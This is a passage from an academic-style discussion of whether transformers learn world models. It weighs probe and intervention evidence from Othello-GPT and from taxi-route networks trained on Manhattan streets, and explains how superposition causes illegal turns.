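For Othello, w is the game and o(w) is its list of moves. The function φ labels each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", and g is the linear probe that recovers these labels from the activation. Both functions have to be simple, because otherwise almost any activation that preserved the input would count as representing the board.

Further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can compute it from the input, and *emergent* if no equally simple function can compute it from the output. It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, and *local* if all this holds only for some states of the world. Othello-GPT's record of empty squares isn't learned, because a linear function of the moves can compute it. Disc ownership is a better example of a learned world model, since it depends on every capture so far. It also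 seems emergent, because different boards can have the same legal moves.

Real networks rarely satisfy such an equation exactly, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept an approximation that is good enough for the context. A network that matches only approximately may combine a world model with heuristics, and they count the match as evidence for a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour. They give Othello-GPT as one example, citing its "brittle heuristics". This standard is sensible, but two people could agree on every number and still disagree about whether a network has a world model, so it is more informative to state the error rate and the exceptions.

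### The strongest claim about Othello

Premise 1 is true for edits to single squares in the network trained on random games. Premise 2 is also well supported, because the researchers found the directions by training probes to read the board, without selecting them for their effect on the moves. A search for successful swaps can exploit a dormant unit, but nothing in training a probe on ordinary games pushes it to give weight to a unit that never varies. For empty squares, an analysis of the network's weights gave nearly the same direction. The main reservation is that the edits must cover several layers, and the researchers choose their strength.

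For premise 3, the evidence rules out memorized games as a general explanation. Late shortcuts could explain some predictions, but not why editing a square has the right effects. For premise 4, the state carries information about the board and the network uses it, but these experiments don't establish that the state can misrepresent the board during ordinary play, because this network makes almost no mistakes for misrepresentation to explain. Premise 5 holds with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", but not with "black" and "white".

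The evidence therefore supports, at most, the claim that directions in the activations of the network trained on random games represent whether each square is empty, holds a disc of the player to move, or holds an opponent's disc. The network uses these directions to predict legal next moves in ordinary games, though in the second half of a game it doesn't rely on them alone. When a vector is added to reverse a disc's colour, the network predicts exactly the right list of legal moves at least 95 per cent of the time. Premise 6 holds for this claim, but not for one that also covers the network trained on championship games or new tasks.

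### A street map that looked incoherent

In the Othello case, researchers looked inside a network that already behaved almost perfectly, whereas the Manhattan case started with failures. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides, each consisting of an origin, a destination and a series of turns in eight compass directions. The best network, trained on random walks through the streets, chose legal turns 99 per cent of the time. Because even a random guess is sometimes legal, Vafa and colleagues used more demanding tests.

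One test checked whether the network allowed the same continuations for two routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination, as it should. The network scored 100 per cent when the comparison covered only the next turn, but 50 per cent when it covered longer continuations. The researchers also drew the street map that the network's rides implied, and it was tangled, with many streets that don't exist. When they forced the taxi to make detours, the network's performance dropped sharply. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true map.

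A map drawn from a network's outputs can make rare errors look worse than they are. If each move has a 0.15 per cent chance of being illegal, about 8.6 per cent of 60-move rides will contain at least one illegal move, and thousands of rides drawn together will show hundreds of false streets. More importantly, a driver with an accurate map can still take a wrong turn if she loses track of where she is.

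### The map inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's activations. For each of about 4,500 intersections, they averaged the activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction for that intersection. They then used these directions to read the taxi's position on rides that had played no part in finding them. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, the reading was correct at least nine times in ten.

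They then tested whether changing the encoded position changes the next turn. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one move from its destination, and T is another intersection from which a different single move reaches the same destination. The researchers subtracted the direction for X from the activation and added the one for T, both at 1.5 times their usual size. The edit succeeded if the network then chose the turn that leads from T to the destination.

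By this test, 99.3 per cent of 4,202 intersections passed, but an intersection passed if the edit worked in even one of its eligible scenes, and there were about six per intersection on average. If every edit had an even chance of success, about 98 per cent of intersections with six scenes would pass. It is more informative that the edit worked in more than half the scenes for 94.0 per cent of intersections, and in every scene for 65.8 per cent. In 200 scenes that the researchers used to choose the strength of the edit, the success rate was 93 per cent, compared with 8 per cent using the directions of random intersections and zero with no edit. Over all the scenes, the average success rate was between 82 and 87 per cent in each of three networks trained on random walks, including this one.

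A street map must show how intersections connect, so Beckmann and colleagues tested this too. They inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a legal turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most afterwards. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. With more than 4,500 candidates, this is far better than chance.

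In another test, linear probes read the next intersection from the activations during ordinary rides, with 89.2 per cent accuracy at intersections left out of the probes' training. This result is less direct, because the intersection directions also encode latitude and longitude, and a probe might use that layout to infer where a turn leads. The insertion test doesn't depend on such a probe, but it puts the network in an artificial state that lacks most of the ride's history.

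The network also has a compass-like state that encodes the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, at least 99.5 per cent of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached 23 per cent of distant destinations, down from 94 per cent. Keeping to the streets and finding the way to a destination therefore depend partly on different states.

### How an accurate map leads to illegal turns

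The failures that Vafa and colleagues found were still real. In the stress test, where the network completes rides between sampled pairs of places, 8.5 per cent of rides contained an illegal move. In the detour test, which often forces the taxi to take the least likely legal turn, 25.6 per cent did.

Both tests go well outside the network's usual range. The typical distance between origin and destination was 32 moves in the stress test, compared with 9 in training. Situations in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go almost never appeared in training. They made up 0.1 per cent of ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent of the stress test, but accounted for 57 per cent of the illegal moves.

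The network stores its intersections as about 4,500 directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and 90 per cent of the directions' variation lies in only 244 dimensions. The directions therefore overlap, an arrangement called superposition, and activity along one also registers along others.

Suppose the taxi is at A, and the activation has a signal of strength w along A's direction, plus some noise. A's score is then about w. If B's direction has a cosine similarity of c with A's, B scores cw plus the noise along its own direction. B therefore overtakes A when that noise exceeds

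(1 − c)w.

With c = 0.4 and w = 500, the noise would have to exceed 300. If the signal weakens to 240, noise of 144 is enough. The typical noise along any one direction was only 50 to 60, but there are thousands of competing directions, and the noise along one of them is sometimes much larger.

Many of these mistakes are harmless. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so the network usually confuses places where the same moves are possible. It can then recover its true position from its record of recent positions. The mistake matters when the signal gets so weak that the network confuses its position with an intersection that has different legal turns.

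This accounted for about a quarter of the illegal moves in the stress test. In another quarter, the true intersection still had the highest score, but weaker activity for wrong intersections promoted an illegal turn. In 29 per cent, the leading wrong intersection hardly overlapped with the true one, so a badly weakened signal was a bigger problem than overlap. Most of the rest came late in long rides, when the network also tended strongly to stop. Interference therefore explains a large part of the illegal moves, but not all of them.

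The researchers tested this explanation by adding the true intersection's direction after every move. The share of stress-test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and successful detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. The edit supplies the taxi's location but not which turns are legal there, so the network must already have had information about the legal turns. More than a quarter of detours still failed, so a good deal remains unexplained.

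### The strongest claim about Manhattan

The test with the moved position supports premise 1, provided researchers report the stricter success rates. Premise 2 is also well supported, because the researchers derived the directions from ordinary rides, and when a wrong intersection became active during an unedited ride, the network made the expected kind of mistake.

In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the activations identified the shared intersection, including in the 94 pairs that failed the continuation test. Moving the destination farther away, with the routes unchanged, lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167, so the difficulty was in the long continuations. Premise 3 is therefore fairly secure against the rival mechanism that the test might seem to favour, in which the network treats two routes to one place as if they led to different places.

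Premise 4 has better support in the Manhattan case than in Othello, because the repairs come close to meeting Harding's test for misrepresentation. The network makes a mistake without intervention, the activation indicates the wrong place, and correcting the activation often removes the mistake. Beckmann and colleagues also argue that the network exploits a structural correspondence, which is the further condition that Williams adopts. The evidence for this is stronger for individual intersections than for the relations between them.

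The directions probably represent individual intersections and also carry information about which turns the taxi can legally make there. A rival interpretation of the content in premise 5 is that each direction represents only a set of legal turns. The directions do cluster by these sets, of which there are just 104. But this interpretation can't explain why the activations distinguish thousands of intersections, or why inserting the direction for one intersection and making a turn usually activates the direction for the correct next one.

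The strongest claim the evidence supports is that the 48-layer network trained on random walks has directions in its activations that represent individual intersections of the street map behind its training data, and that it uses those directions to choose legal turns. This holds for rides like those in training, where interventions that move the encoded position succeed more than 80 per cent of the time on average. The network also represents most of the street connections, but there is less evidence that it uses them. On long rides far from the destination, the same directions remain usable, but the network often fails to activate the right one strongly enough. Premise 6 doesn't support the claim that the network navigates reliably under all conditions. Wu would add that using this map doesn't show that the network could learn another city's map.

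### What a failure outside the training range can show

The illegal turns were good evidence that the network couldn't navigate reliably, but only weak evidence that it lacked an internal map. When a network fails on unfamiliar inputs, researchers can't tell from the failure alone whether it has no suitable representation or has one and can't use it properly there.

Researchers also should not assume that a hidden map lies behind every failure. Beckmann and colleagues had evidence for the map on ordinary rides, could explain where failures should occur, and made repairs that removed many of them without telling the network which turns were legal. Without such evidence, blaming every illegal move on unusual conditions would be another way of narrowing the domain to exclude failures.

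Another network, trained only on shortest paths, failed every detour. A trained probe could identify the taxi's position 92 per cent of the time, but moving the encoded position along the probe's directions changed the turn as predicted in only about 20 per cent of scenes, and moving it along the averaged directions did so in about 35 per cent. Information about the taxi's position was present, but the evidence that the network used it as a map was much weaker. The same kind of failure therefore needs a different explanation in each network.
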